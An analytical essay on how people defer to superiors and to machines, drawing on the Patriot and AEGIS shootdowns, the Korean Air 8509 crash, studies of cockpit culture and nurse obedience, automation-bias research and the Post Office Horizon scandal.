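Two American missile defence systems allow a closer comparison, because they are similar machines run by different employers. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors to them. Crews can identify targets by hand, let the system pick out threats while they decide whether to fire, or let it fire by itself unless they stop it. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army taught its crews to favour the machine, while the Navy taught its crews to favour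 human judgement.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics later said that crews trained by rote drills and got little practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to the crews' confidence in it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misidentified and shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was not in automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found a chain of human and machine failures, with faults in the operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software.

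On an AEGIS ship, several qualified sailors share the job of identifying aircraft, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe, which sends an aircraft a signal and waits for the correct reply, may be faulty. But in July 1988, the AEGIS cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people, after the crew reported a descending military aircraft even though the system had correctly shown a climbing civilian one. The crew were fighting Iranian ships at the time, had been warned of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

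The accidents fit the argument, since the Patriot operators accepted a wrong identification from their system and the Vincennes crew disregarded a correct one. But two accidents are not enough to show that doctrine caused either error. Kahn and colleagues don't report how many aircraft each system's crews identified correctly, so nobody can tell from these cases which service made more mistakes. The death tolls don't show this either, because they depend mainly on how many people were aboard. The crews also faced different threats 15 years apart, and the stress of a sea battle might have led to the Vincennes error under any doctrine.

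The dates further weaken the argument about the Navy. Its manual appeared three years after the shootdown, so it is not evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned, and its warnings may be a response to the disaster. The Army's guidance, by contrast, predates the deaths it is meant to explain.

The manual also shows that distrusting a machine is different from being cautious. Under its rules, crews who get no correct reply from an aircraft should seek more information, but if time is short, they should assume the aircraft is hostile. A sailor who follows that rule may fire on an airliner despite doubting the equipment.

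## When a superior's authority keeps a fault unchallenged

An employer's rules for handling doubts apply only once someone voices a doubt, and that person is often junior to the one who must act on it. If the authority gradient between them is steep, the junior may notice a fault but keep quiet, or may speak up and be ignored.

### Why a junior goes along

A junior who agrees with a superior has found the evidence convincing, whereas one who defers accepts the superior's view because of rank. Obedience means carrying out an order, which people can do while thinking it wrong and even saying so. Someone who keeps silent from fear of blame still believes the superior is mistaken, but expects a reprimand or worse for pointing it out. An observer may not be able to tell these cases apart, or distinguish them from that of a junior who never noticed the fault.

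Enomoto and Geisler (2017), in *Culture and Plane Crashes*, treat speaking up as a choice in which a co-pilot weighs the benefit of correcting the captain against the "psychic cost" of questioning a superior. Adding two probabilities to their comparison helps to separate the motives. Let *q* be the chance, in the junior's opinion, that the superior is wrong, *h* the chance that the superior will listen, *L* the loss that a correction would avert, and *k* the personal cost of speaking. The junior should speak if

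*q* × *h* × *L* > *k*.

Deference lowers *q* because the junior assumes that someone of higher rank must be right. Fear of blame raises *k*, and having been ignored before lowers *h*.

If a first officer values his life at 10,000 times the discomfort of contradicting his captain, and thinks the captain is as likely to listen as not, he should speak once he sees more than one chance in 5,000 that the captain's error will kill them both. Embarrassment alone therefore doesn't explain well why someone who knows he is about to crash stays silent. It better explains the silence of a nurse, whose patient bears the risk, or of a first officer early in an error, when the danger still seems remote. But pilots don't make this calculation in the cockpit, and a lifelong habit of not contradicting elders may keep a first officer quiet before he has weighed the risk.

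Superiors also tend to have more experience, which is a sensible reason to give their opinions some weight. Respect for that experience is hard to distinguish from deference to rank, particularly when the junior is new to the job.

### Korean Air Cargo flight 8509

On 22 December 1999, a Korean Air Boeing 747 freighter took off from London Stansted for Milan and crashed within about two minutes, killing all four people aboard. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) published its findings in *Aircraft Accident Report No:3/2003* (2003). The Flight Safety Foundation's *Erroneous Roll-attitude Indication Cited In Loss of Control of B-747 Freighter* (2004) quotes the investigation at length.

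Each pilot had an attitude director indicator, which shows whether the aircraft's nose is up or down (pitch) and how far it is banking (roll). A standby instrument provided a third reading. The captain's indicator showed the correct pitch but level wings throughout the flight, because a navigation unit was sending it bad data. The first officer's indicator and the standby were both correct, according to Aviation Today (2003). A comparator sounded horns and lit warning lights when the two pilots' indicators differed by more than four degrees for more than a second.

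The crew who flew the aircraft to Stansted had encountered the same fault after leaving Tashkent. When the warning went off, their captain compared the three instruments, saw that his own was wrong and handed control to his first officer. He later switched his indicator to another navigation unit, which fixed the problem, but he switched it back after landing. His flight engineer reported the fault to the airline's ground engineer. At Stansted, engineers reseated a connector and tested the indicator, which worked, but they did not replace the unit that supplied its data. They lacked the manual that contained this instruction. The AAIB did not establish whether anyone told the outgoing crew about the fault.

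The outgoing captain was 57 and had 8,495 hours on the 747, while the first officer was 33 and had 195. They were ready to leave at 17:27 but waited almost an hour for permission to taxi, and the captain grew frustrated. He reprimanded the first officer for not answering a radio call, then criticised him twice more before takeoff. The AAIB considered that these remarks helped discourage the other crew members, especially the first officer, from speaking up. Korean listeners found the captain's manner derogatory, according to Aviation Today.

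The aircraft took off in darkness and entered cloud at about 400 feet. The Flight Safety Foundation gives this sequence:

| Point in the flight | Comparator warning | What the crew said |
|---|---|---|
| 600 feet, about 17 seconds after takeoff | Yes | Nothing audible about the warning |
| 1,200 feet | Yes | The first officer said where to turn, and the captain replied that the distance reading was not working |
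| Soon afterwards | Yes | The first officer gave the heading for the turn |
| After the left turn began | Yes | The flight engineer said, "Bank is not working" |
| As the turn steepened | Not recorded in the account | The captain told the first officer to ask for radar guidance, and the flight engineer said, "bank, bank" |
| Before impact | Not recorded in the account | The flight engineer mentioned the "standby indicator", then said "bank" again |

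Neither pilot mentioned the warnings or the aircraft's attitude. The plane hit the ground banked nearly 90 degrees to the left, with its nose about 40 degrees down.

The flight engineer had noticed the fault and seems to have judged that the captain's indicator was wrong. He spoke four times, but he named the problem without telling the captain to level the wings. His attempt failed at the fourth step because the captain did not heed him.

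The first officer's silence is harder to classify. The AAIB concluded that he either did not monitor the aircraft's attitude or did so and failed to alert the captain. The AAIB said it was "a matter of conjecture" whether other duties had distracted him or he had felt inhibited. Deference played a part only if he noticed the fault and felt too inhibited to challenge the captain, not if distraction kept him from noticing it.

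The first officer may have stayed silent because the captain's rebukes inhibited him or because his workload distracted him. He was inexperienced and was handling the radio and navigation during the turn. Aviation Today adds that he cancelled the first comparator warning, but the Flight Safety Foundation's account does not mention this. If he did cancel it, he must have heard the horn, but he could have silenced it without understanding what it meant. The flight engineer was also Korean and junior to the captain, yet he spoke. He had far more experience than the first officer, and the recorded rebukes were not aimed at him. Those differences explain the contrast between the two men better than nationality does.

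Deference also cannot explain the captain's own mistake. His faulty indicator still correctly showed the nose dropping, but the AAIB found no evidence that he responded. The AAIB suggested that he was concentrating on the distance reading because he wanted to turn at exactly the right point in an area with noise monitoring.

The AAIB did not list national culture among the five causes of the flight 8509 crash, but it recommended that Korean Air adapt imported training material to Korean culture. When the report came out, Clement's (2003) *Jumbo jet crashed near Stansted after known fault went unrepaired* led with the maintenance failure. Ten years later, after an Asiana airliner crashed at San Francisco, AVweb's *More on Asiana 214* cited flight 8509 as an example of cultural reluctance to question superiors, although the investigators had left open whether culture played a part.

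### An overdose ordered by telephone

In a study published in 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger telephone hospital nurses, introduce himself as a doctor and order a drug for a patient. The drug was actually a harmless placebo. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give it before an observer stopped them.

The nurses had good reasons to refuse. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* explains that they had never met the caller, hospital rules did not allow telephone orders for medication, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the dose of 20 mg was twice the maximum printed on the box. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would not give the drug, so people's predictions of their own defiance are evidently unreliable.

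But only about half of the nurses who complied had noticed that the dose was too high. The others may have shown deference to doctors by breaking the rule on telephone orders, but they did not knowingly prepare an overdose. To prevent the overdose, an employer would have to help those nurses notice it and encourage all of the nurses to object.

Rank and Jacobson (1977) ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug that nurses knew well, and let the nurses talk to colleagues as usual. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give it. Both this sample and Hofling's were small, but the difference between their results is far too large to be chance. If each study's nurses were a random sample, the true compliance rate would probably be 77–100% under Hofling's conditions and 1–35% under Rank and Jacobson's.

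Rank and Jacobson deliberately changed Hofling's conditions by using a drug the nurses knew and letting them consult colleagues, so their result mainly shows that compliance depends on those conditions. Simply Psychology instead takes the conflicting results as a sign that Hofling's finding is unreliable. A nurse who knows what too much Valium does can notice the overdose and give the doctor a reason for refusing. One who can consult colleagues may learn that they share her doubt. The study changed both conditions at once, so it cannot show which mattered more. Nurses may also have become more assertive in the 11 years between the experiments.

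Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, also in the United States, varied such conditions separately. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. With the experimenter in the room, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum. When he gave his orders by telephone, about one in five did. When two supposed fellow volunteers refused to go on, 4 of 40 continued to the maximum. The last result supports the idea that consultation helped Rank and Jacobson's nurses, since seeing someone else refuse makes refusal easier.

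Many of Milgram's volunteers protested aloud and then obeyed, so people who challenge an order may still carry it out. His telephone result also makes the behaviour of Hofling's nurses more striking. The nurses may have obeyed more readily because giving drugs on a doctor's orders was part of their normal work, whereas giving electric shocks was unfamiliar to Milgram's volunteers. Responsibility may matter too. For *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent questionnaires to 500 nurses about the last time they had carried out or defied an order they thought might harm a patient. JoVE, a publisher of teaching material, discusses this work in connection with how responsible nurses feel for the outcome. The survey leaves out harmful orders that nurses did not recognise as harmful.

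### The claim that national deference causes crashes

Americans complied readily in these experiments, although the United States scores fairly low on power distance. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell nevertheless argued in *Outliers* (2008) that national differences in deference help explain why some countries' airlines crash more than others. His chapter *The Ethnic Theory of Plane Crashes* made Korean Air the best-known example. He told Fortune, as quoted by Salon (2008), "What they were struggling with was a cultural legacy, that Korean culture is hierarchical."

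Gladwell proposed that the mechanism is mitigated speech, in which a junior softens a warning into a hint or polite suggestion. A modern airliner needs two pilots who check each other, so a captain who receives only hints loses much of the benefit of having a co-pilot. Korean Air had an unusually bad safety record in the 1990s and later improved greatly. Some earlier research also supports Gladwell. According to Enomoto and Geisler, a 1993 Boeing study found higher accident rates in countries with high power distance, and Soeters and Boer (2000) found the same among the air forces of 14 NATO countries. The military result is weaker support for his explanation, because many military aircraft carry only one pilot, who has no captain to defer to.

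A Korean Air captain named Ko partly supported the argument. He told FlightGlobal that the captain was typically an old man and the first officer a young one, in a society where the father makes the decisions at home. But he also said that most former air force pilots were less authoritarian than their reputation, and that some struggled to share work in a cockpit after 10 to 15 years of flying alone. That difficulty would come from their previous job, and training could address it in pilots of any nationality.

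Poor training is the main rival explanation. In the Fortune interview, Gladwell rejected the idea that Korean Air's pilots were badly trained, yet his chapter quotes a report that criticised the training of first officers on its older 747s. In 1998, the Flight Safety Foundation also found weaknesses in the airline's training curriculum, its system for promoting captains and the standardisation of its operations. *Foreign Airline Safety versus U.S. Major Airlines* (Greenspun, 2009) suggests that foreign airlines do worse because their first officers have hardly ever commanded an aircraft. This inexperience may make them slow to recognise a captain's bad decision.

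The airline's safety improved after the Stansted crash, but the improvement does not show how much of the earlier danger came from deference, because many things changed at once. The airline tightened its requirements for promotion, trained pilots to handle instrument failures, posted more technicians abroad and equipped every aircraft with the manual that the Stansted engineers had lacked. Crews may also have become more willing to challenge captains.

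Gladwell's individual cases have other explanations too. When Korean Air flight 801 crashed on Guam in 1997, killing 228 people, the captain was tired, according to Wikipedia's *Intercultural and Plane Crashes*. The first officer urged him to abandon the landing, but only six seconds before impact, according to VOA's report on the US investigation. The crew had never flown together before. Avianca flight 52, from Bogotá to New York, ran out of fuel after its crew did not make clear to controllers how little they had left. The pilots were speaking English as a second language to controllers who were not their superiors, and MPR News' *Why do airplanes crash?* (2008) notes that English is mandatory on international flights. But language cannot explain why the captain at Stansted did not respond to his flight engineer's first warning, which was in Korean.

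Two Japanese crew members failed to stop a drunk American captain from flying a Japan Airlines cargo plane, which crashed at Anchorage in 1977. Cookson cites Strauch's (2010) interpretation that they wanted to avoid humiliating him. But the captain had 23,252 flying hours, compared with 1,603 for the first officer and 4,920 for the flight engineer, so the authority gradient would have been steep in any country.

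Captains from countries with low power distance have also ignored juniors. Before the runway collision at Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people, a Dutch flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear of the runway. The Dutch captain replied "Oh, yes" and continued the takeoff. The United States has similar cases. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) describes how the crew of Kalitta flight 808 ignored a flight engineer's two warnings about low airspeed while the captain looked for a light on the ground. On TWA flight 514, the captain did not acknowledge the first officer's repeated remarks about the altimeter.

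A junior Korean pilot can also be too forceful. In 1994, a Canadian captain and a Korean first officer fought during the landing of Korean Air flight 2033, and the aircraft ran off the runway. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, they could have safely landed or gone around but did neither.

### Accident rates in 68 countries

Individual crashes can illustrate either side of this dispute, so Enomoto and Geisler compared countries. They counted accidents that destroyed or substantially damaged an aircraft in 68 countries between 1970 and 2012. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sum of flights, income per head, winter precipitation and power distance that best fit the number of accidents in each country. They used income per head as a proxy for the quality of airports, maintenance and training.

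Enomoto and Geisler found that power distance predicted more accidents even after they allowed for the other factors. Each additional point was associated with 0.498 more accidents, a result statistically significant at the 5% level, so a country 20 points higher would have had about ten more over the 43 years. Individualism predicted fewer accidents, while uncertainty avoidance made no significant difference. They conclude that culture matters and that airlines should continue to train crews to communicate directly.

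Their own data include some awkward cases for that conclusion:

| Country | Power distance | Accidents | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 104 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Nigeria | 77 | 71 | 75.6 |
| South Korea | 60 | 15 | 2.6 |
| United States | 40 | 1,335 | 4.5 |
| Canada | 39 | 323 | 13.8 |

With the published weights, the model predicts more than 50 accidents for South Korea, which had 15, and more than 60 for Malaysia, which had 5. One reason is that the model adds the same number of accidents for each point of power distance whether a country has 400,000 flights or 300 million. Each flight is another chance for a co-pilot's silence to contribute to a crash, so the effect of power distance should grow with the number of flights. The United States also had about ten times as many flights as any other country, so it has a large influence on the results.

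Income per head is a weak proxy for the quality of a country's aviation infrastructure. In the paper, its correlation is 0.14 with investment in airports and 0.05 with spending on their maintenance, and most countries had no data on either. Power distance may therefore reflect differences in infrastructure that income does not capture. Eleven Arab countries also share one power distance score, so they provide less independent evidence than eleven countries with separate scores would.

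The accident rates in the table count accidents of corporate and military aircraft but only the flights of airlines, which may exaggerate the rates of countries with many private jets. If the researchers assigned accidents to the country where they happened, South Korea's rate leaves out the Korean Air crashes at Guam and Stansted. The low Korean figure therefore does not show that Korean Air was safe in the 1990s.

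Comparing only rich countries removes some of the difference in infrastructure. Of the 68 countries, 21 had an income per head above $30,000. Nine of these had power distance scores of 50 or more, and their median was 2.8 accidents per million flights. The other twelve had a median of 4.0. This simple comparison relies on the same faulty accident counts, but it gives no sign that deference makes flying more dangerous in rich countries. Barnett (2019) instead measured passengers' risk of death per boarding between 2008 and 2017, and found that it varied less among what he called traditional First-World nations than one would expect by chance.

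### What crews said before 172 accidents

Noort and colleagues read the cockpit transcripts of 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, involving airlines from 42 countries, because accident rates cannot show whether anybody kept quiet. They marked every remark in which a captain, first officer or flight engineer raised a hazard, and recorded whether others acted on it, agreed, disagreed or ignored it.

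Somebody in the crew raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents. In one of those two, a bomb destroyed the aircraft. But this count includes hazards raised by the captain and remarks made when the crash was already unavoidable. It would include the Guam first officer's call six seconds before impact, although a crew needs to hear such a challenge much earlier.

Power distance did affect who raised hazards. When the airline's home country scored 50 points higher on power distance, the odds that a junior's remark raised a hazard were about a third lower. If juniors raised hazards in 14% of their remarks in one country, they would do so in about 10% in a country scoring 50 points higher. Captains raised hazards more often in countries with high power distance. These results are the most direct support for Gladwell's mechanism, but both were only just statistically significant, and the researchers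 did not know individual pilots' nationalities.

Noort and colleagues found no significant link between power distance and how well others listened to juniors. Across countries, juniors raised fewer hazards in accidents where colleagues had responded poorly. A captain who dismisses the first warning may therefore hear fewer later.

The study uses only transcripts from flights that ended in accidents, so it leaves out flights on which a challenge prevented one. Suppose captains in each of two countries make 1,000 dangerous errors and heed 80% of challenges, and every uncorrected error causes an accident. If juniors in the first country challenge 900 errors, 280 accidents follow, and 180 of them (64%) include a challenge. If juniors in the second country challenge 500 errors, 600 accidents follow, and 100 of them (17%) include a challenge. Juniors in the first country challenge 1.8 times as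 many errors, but the share of accidents with a challenge is nearly four times as high. To measure how often juniors challenge captains, and how often it works, researchers would need recordings of near misses and ordinary flights, which airlines keep confidential.

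## When the machine itself is treated as an authority

In 1998 Robert Helmreich and Ashleigh Merritt suggested that some pilots defer to the flight computer much as a first officer may defer to a captain because of his rank. Helmreich and colleagues repeat the idea, writing that pilots in some cultures may treat the computer as "a high status, electronic crewmember not to be questioned". They used this idea to explain why pilots from countries with high power distance liked automation more, and they added that such deference is clearly inappropriate in many situations.

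If they are right, better instruments would not be enough to prevent some accidents, because an overseer could see the fault and still give way. Teaching juniors to contradict a captain might also make them readier to overrule an autopilot. The conjecture depends on four claims:

1. Some groups question their superiors less than others do.
2. People can treat a machine as if it had rank.
3. People who seldom question superiors also seldom question a machine with rank.
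4. Their deference stops them from challenging the machine even when they have evidence of a fault.

The claim about superiors has some support, but the claims about machines are harder to establish. On Helmreich's Command Scale, pilots in Morocco, the Philippines and Taiwan were the most accepting of autocratic captains, and those in Ireland, Denmark and Norway were among the least. Juniors at airlines from countries with high power distance also raised somewhat fewer hazards before accidents.

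### Whether people obey robots

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a robot guided volunteers to a meeting room, and did so badly for half of them. Smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. The robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door the volunteers had used to come in. All 26 followed its directions, including those it had just guided badly. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave by the door they knew.

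The volunteers may have followed the robot for reasons other than its rank. It had a sign identifying it as an emergency guide, so they could reasonably assume that somebody had programmed it with the escape routes. Those routes might still be correct even if the robot got lost on the way to a meeting. Volunteers in a university experiment may also expect the researchers to keep them safe.

In *Obedience to Robot*, Grzyb and colleagues (2023) had some participants take orders from a humanoid robot in the role of Milgram's experimenter, and others from a human. About 90% of each group obeyed to the end. People will evidently follow a machine's orders, even unpleasant ones. But obedience was so high that the experiment had little room to show a difference between the robot and the human. The participants also knew that a university had put the robot in charge, so they may have been obeying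 the university.

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier and colleagues (2013) gave people a tedious task, renaming computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes. When participants wanted to stop, either a person or a small robot urged them to continue. In the human's group, 86% kept going to the end, compared with 46% in the robot's group. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a robot in a position of authority can influence people, though less than a person can.

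These experiments took place in the United States, Poland and Canada, and none compared cultures. If every volunteer at an American university follows the robot, the same experiment cannot show more obedience in a country with greater power distance. A study of cultural differences would need a situation in which some people refuse.

Overseers also differ from these volunteers because they are in charge of the machine. Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to oversight in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants identified simulated targets as enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion and made the final decision. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants reversed their judgement in most of these cases, which made them less accurate. The pictures were hard to judge, so participants may simply have thought the robot could see better.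 A more human-like appearance raised trust only modestly, and a physical robot was no more persuasive than one on a screen.

### Whether deference to people extends to machines

Researchers need to measure deference to captains and deference to computers in the same individuals to learn whether people who show one also show the other. Helmreich and colleagues had part of the necessary data because they asked pilots for their views on both command and automation in one questionnaire. But they published only national averages, and a questionnaire does not record whether a pilot overruled a computer that was wrong.

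The other studies of culture also do not show that a person's own power distance predicts how often that person gives way to a faulty machine. Chan and Harris asked the same pilots about both subjects but did not observe them at work. Chien and colleagues observed behaviour in the drone experiment but explained it with country scores. The four studies in the Peking University seminar abstract linked power distance to trust in AI, not to what people do.

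There is also reason to doubt that deference to superiors and deference to machines go together. Juniors may keep quiet because they assume a superior must be right, because they don't want to embarrass him, or because they fear a bad report. Only the first reason carries over easily to a machine, since a first officer who disconnects an autopilot can't embarrass it or be punished by it. Someone who stays silent in front of superiors out of tact or fear may therefore overrule a computer freely, unless a superior has told him to use it.

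### Not looking and not acting

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system, or relies on its lack of an alert, without consulting contrary evidence that is readily available. For example, an overseer might follow a faulty system without looking at a working instrument that shows the correct reading, so he has no contrary reading to dismiss out of deference. In the strong form, the person is aware of the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. The paper describes the weak form as similar to complacency and often negligent, and the strong form as deference to the machine.

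An observer cannot always tell the two apart. The Royal Majesty's second officer heard a lookout report white water but did not act, and we cannot tell from this whether he understood what it meant.

Some cases belong in neither category. The Israeli military used a system called Lavender to list potential targets in Gaza, and analysts reportedly sometimes spent only seconds on each one. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no reasonable chance to verify a target, the errors resulted from wrongful use of the system and not from automation bias. The same reasoning applies to any overseer whose employer sets a pace that rules out checking.

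In the best-known experiment on contrary evidence, by Mosier and colleagues (1992), an automated checklist gave pilots the wrong instruction during a simulated engine fire, which was to shut down the engine that was not burning. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% complied even though other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice, while only 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Automation had a large effect, but not necessarily because pilots treated it as an authority. Unless the traditional checklist also named the wrong engine, pilots who used it had no wrong instruction to follow. The percentages also don't show how many pilots looked at the other indicators.

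The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues concluded in 2000 that people show automation bias mainly to save effort. They use the system's answer as a shortcut instead of gathering information themselves, and need not believe that the machine has any special authority. In the group's data, believing that computers make better decisions was only weakly related to following wrong advice. In an earlier study by the same group, however, such beliefs strongly predicted following advice that contradicted the available information. Skitka's explanation is that participants in the earlier study could easily see all the relevant data, so they hardly needed to be vigilant.

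These two results fit the division between weak and strong bias. When contrary evidence takes effort to find, most errors probably happen because people do not look, and their opinion of computers matters little. People who follow the machine even when the contrary evidence is in plain sight are more likely to think highly of it. This is the best evidence here that regard for a machine can stop people from challenging it. But believing that a computer is more competent is different from believing that one has no right to question it, and only the second belief resembles deference to rank.

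Another study by Mosier and colleagues, published in 1998, found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Rank doesn't easily explain this, because a senior captain has less reason than a new first officer to regard the computer as a superior. But the captain has had more time to get used to automation that works, and a habit of not checking it would explain the result without deference.

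### Reliance on a good track record

Even someone who sees the contrary evidence and follows the machine may not be deferring to it. The calculation for an expert who disagrees with a machine also applies to an instrument that disagrees with one. On the same assumptions, if the system is right with probability *r* and the instrument with probability *e*, and the overseer has no other information, his odds that the system is right are

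odds = [*r* / (1 − *r*)] × [(1 − *e*) / *e*] × *A*.

Here *A* is 1 for someone who relies only on the track records, and more than 1 for someone who gives the system extra weight because of its standing.

If the system is right 99% of the time and the instrument 90%, the odds that the system is right when they disagree are 99 × 1/9, or 11 to 1, without any deference. An overseer who follows the system in every such disagreement will be right about 92% of the time. In the other 8%, he will follow a faulty system despite knowing of evidence against it, and an investigator who studied only those cases might conclude that he is deferential. If the system is right only 80% of the time, the odds fall to 4/9, and he should believe the instrument. He would follow the system only if *A* exceeded 2.25.

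Strong automation bias is evidence of deference only when the machine's record does not justify following it. A researcher could test for deference by keeping the reliability of the system and the instrument constant and changing only the system's standing, for example by telling half the participants that senior management had chosen it. If Helmreich and Merritt's conjecture is right, the endorsement should sway people with high power distance more than others.

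### Obeying the company's rules

Pilots may also follow a computer because their employer requires it. The Hong Kong pilots who liked automation most were also the most likely to think their company expected them to always use it. A pilot who complies with such a policy is deferring to managers, and might stop following the computer as soon as they changed the policy.

Helmreich and colleagues found that countries also differ in how strongly pilots believe in written procedures and in not breaking rules. Taiwan, Korea and the Philippines scored highest, and English-speaking countries scored very low. Eight countries are named in both the researchers' chart of answers about written procedures and their chart of attitudes to automation. Across these eight, the two rankings correlate at about 0.67, while power distance and attitudes to automation correlate at about 0.93. Eight countries are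 too few to establish whether power distance or belief in written procedures explains attitudes to automation, especially as Italy, New Zealand and Norway come lowest in all three rankings.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are ambiguous in the same way. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the operators followed the system's classification of aircraft even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. The Army had taught its crews to favour the machine, so what looks like strong automation bias may be deference to the Army more than to the computer.

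### Turning to AI out of distrust in people

Some people may prefer a machine's judgement because they distrust the people they could ask instead. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They asked 55 Colombian psychology and nursing students to choose a guide in each of 30 situations. The options were an AI system such as ChatGPT, a voice assistant, someone their own age, an adult or a priest. The situations ranged from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on someone.

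Students chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28% of the time. They preferred AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. Students who had said they trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose AI.

The design may have produced part of this result. Students had to pick one of five guides, so anyone who ruled out the three humans had to choose AI or a voice assistant, and the students trusted voice assistants less than AI on average. The sample was also small for the statistical method, which fitted separate models to individual situations. Because the students never received any advice, the study shows whom they would ask but not whether they would accept a wrong answer.

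Still, deferred trust implies that people with little faith in human authorities are the most likely to turn to a machine, whereas Helmreich and Merritt would expect the people who defer most to human superiors to defer most to machines. Both could be true in different workplaces. A clerk who suspects his manager of favouritism may welcome a computer's decision as neutral, while one who respects his manager may accept it because the manager endorses it. In a study that included both kinds of worker, the effects could cancel out.

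### The Post Office and Horizon

A machine's authority can also come from an institution that vouches for it. A clear example is the wrongful prosecution of British sub-postmasters, who ran Post Office branches. In 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. Errors in Horizon created apparent shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters for the missing money. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* counts more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) gives more than 900 wrongful prosecutions. The counts may differ because some include cases brought by other prosecutors.

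A sub-postmaster could see that the accounts did not balance but could not see why. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office knew of bugs that would not be apparent to the person at the counter and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that Fujitsu had an office that altered their balances (Westminster Brief, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026).

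The public inquiry into the affair published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Its chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found that Post Office bosses had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as quoted in Payne's (2025) *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. He was satisfied that senior and some less senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault. But the sub-postmasters won in the High Court in 2019, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash the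 remaining convictions.

Deference to a machine explains little of what the Post Office's managers did. Those who knew of the errors were not deceived by Horizon and had their own reasons to defend it. Such an employer fits the term "pathological", which Helmreich and colleagues borrow from the sociologist Ron Westrum for organisations that reject information that might avert a catastrophe. Managers who should have known of the errors but did not may have believed in the system or preferred not to ask.

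The sub-postmasters who blamed the computer did not defer to it either. They noticed that something was wrong, suspected the software and said so, but the people with power over them did not listen, and the Post Office backed the computer against them. Their case differs from Helmreich and Merritt's conjecture, which concerns an operator who does not dare to question the machine.

National culture is not a promising explanation either. A group of British pilots in Hong Kong had one of the lowest power distance scores among the 22 groups on the Command Scale, although pilots may not be typical of Britain. One scandal cannot refute a general tendency, but this one shows that a machine can acquire great authority in a country where people are fairly willing to question superiors.

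### The presumption that computers work properly

English law also treated Horizon as reliable by default. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal case to rule out improper use and show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected its output. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section, and Parliament passed the repeal in 1999. Courts then applied a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

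The barrister Paul Marshall, who represented many sub-postmasters, calls this a "colossal" error, according to Solicitors Journal. He argues that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them by entering the wrong data. Horizon's faults, like the Royal Majesty's lost GPS signal, gave operators no obvious warning.

A defendant may rebut the presumption that a computer is reliable, but needs evidence from inside the system. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, an opinion article by a member of the House of Lords, points out that this puts the burden on the people least able to meet it. The sub-postmasters could only point to the shortfalls, which the prosecution treated as proof of theft. The law presumed that software was reliable even though, the article adds, suppliers commonly refuse in their contracts to guarantee that a program is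 free of errors.

Accounts differ on how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Solicitors Journal argues that it was decisive against the sub-postmasters, and notes that the Post Office had asked for the change in the law. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) reports that nobody appears to have invoked the rule in the Horizon cases, but that it affected them anyway. These accounts are compatible, because a prosecutor who does not have to prove that a computer works has no need to mention the rule. Its absence from the courtroom is therefore weak evidence that it had little influence.

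Other evidence suggests that the presumption was only part of the problem. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the Lords in February 2026 about a woman in Northumberland who had just received a letter overturning her conviction. The Post Office had prosecuted her in 1998, before Horizon and while section 69 was still in force. If the case depended on computer evidence, as he suggested, the old safeguard did not protect her. He also said that when June Tooby, a sub-postmistress, argued that an earlier accounting program called Capture was wrong, the judge dismissed the idea out of hand.

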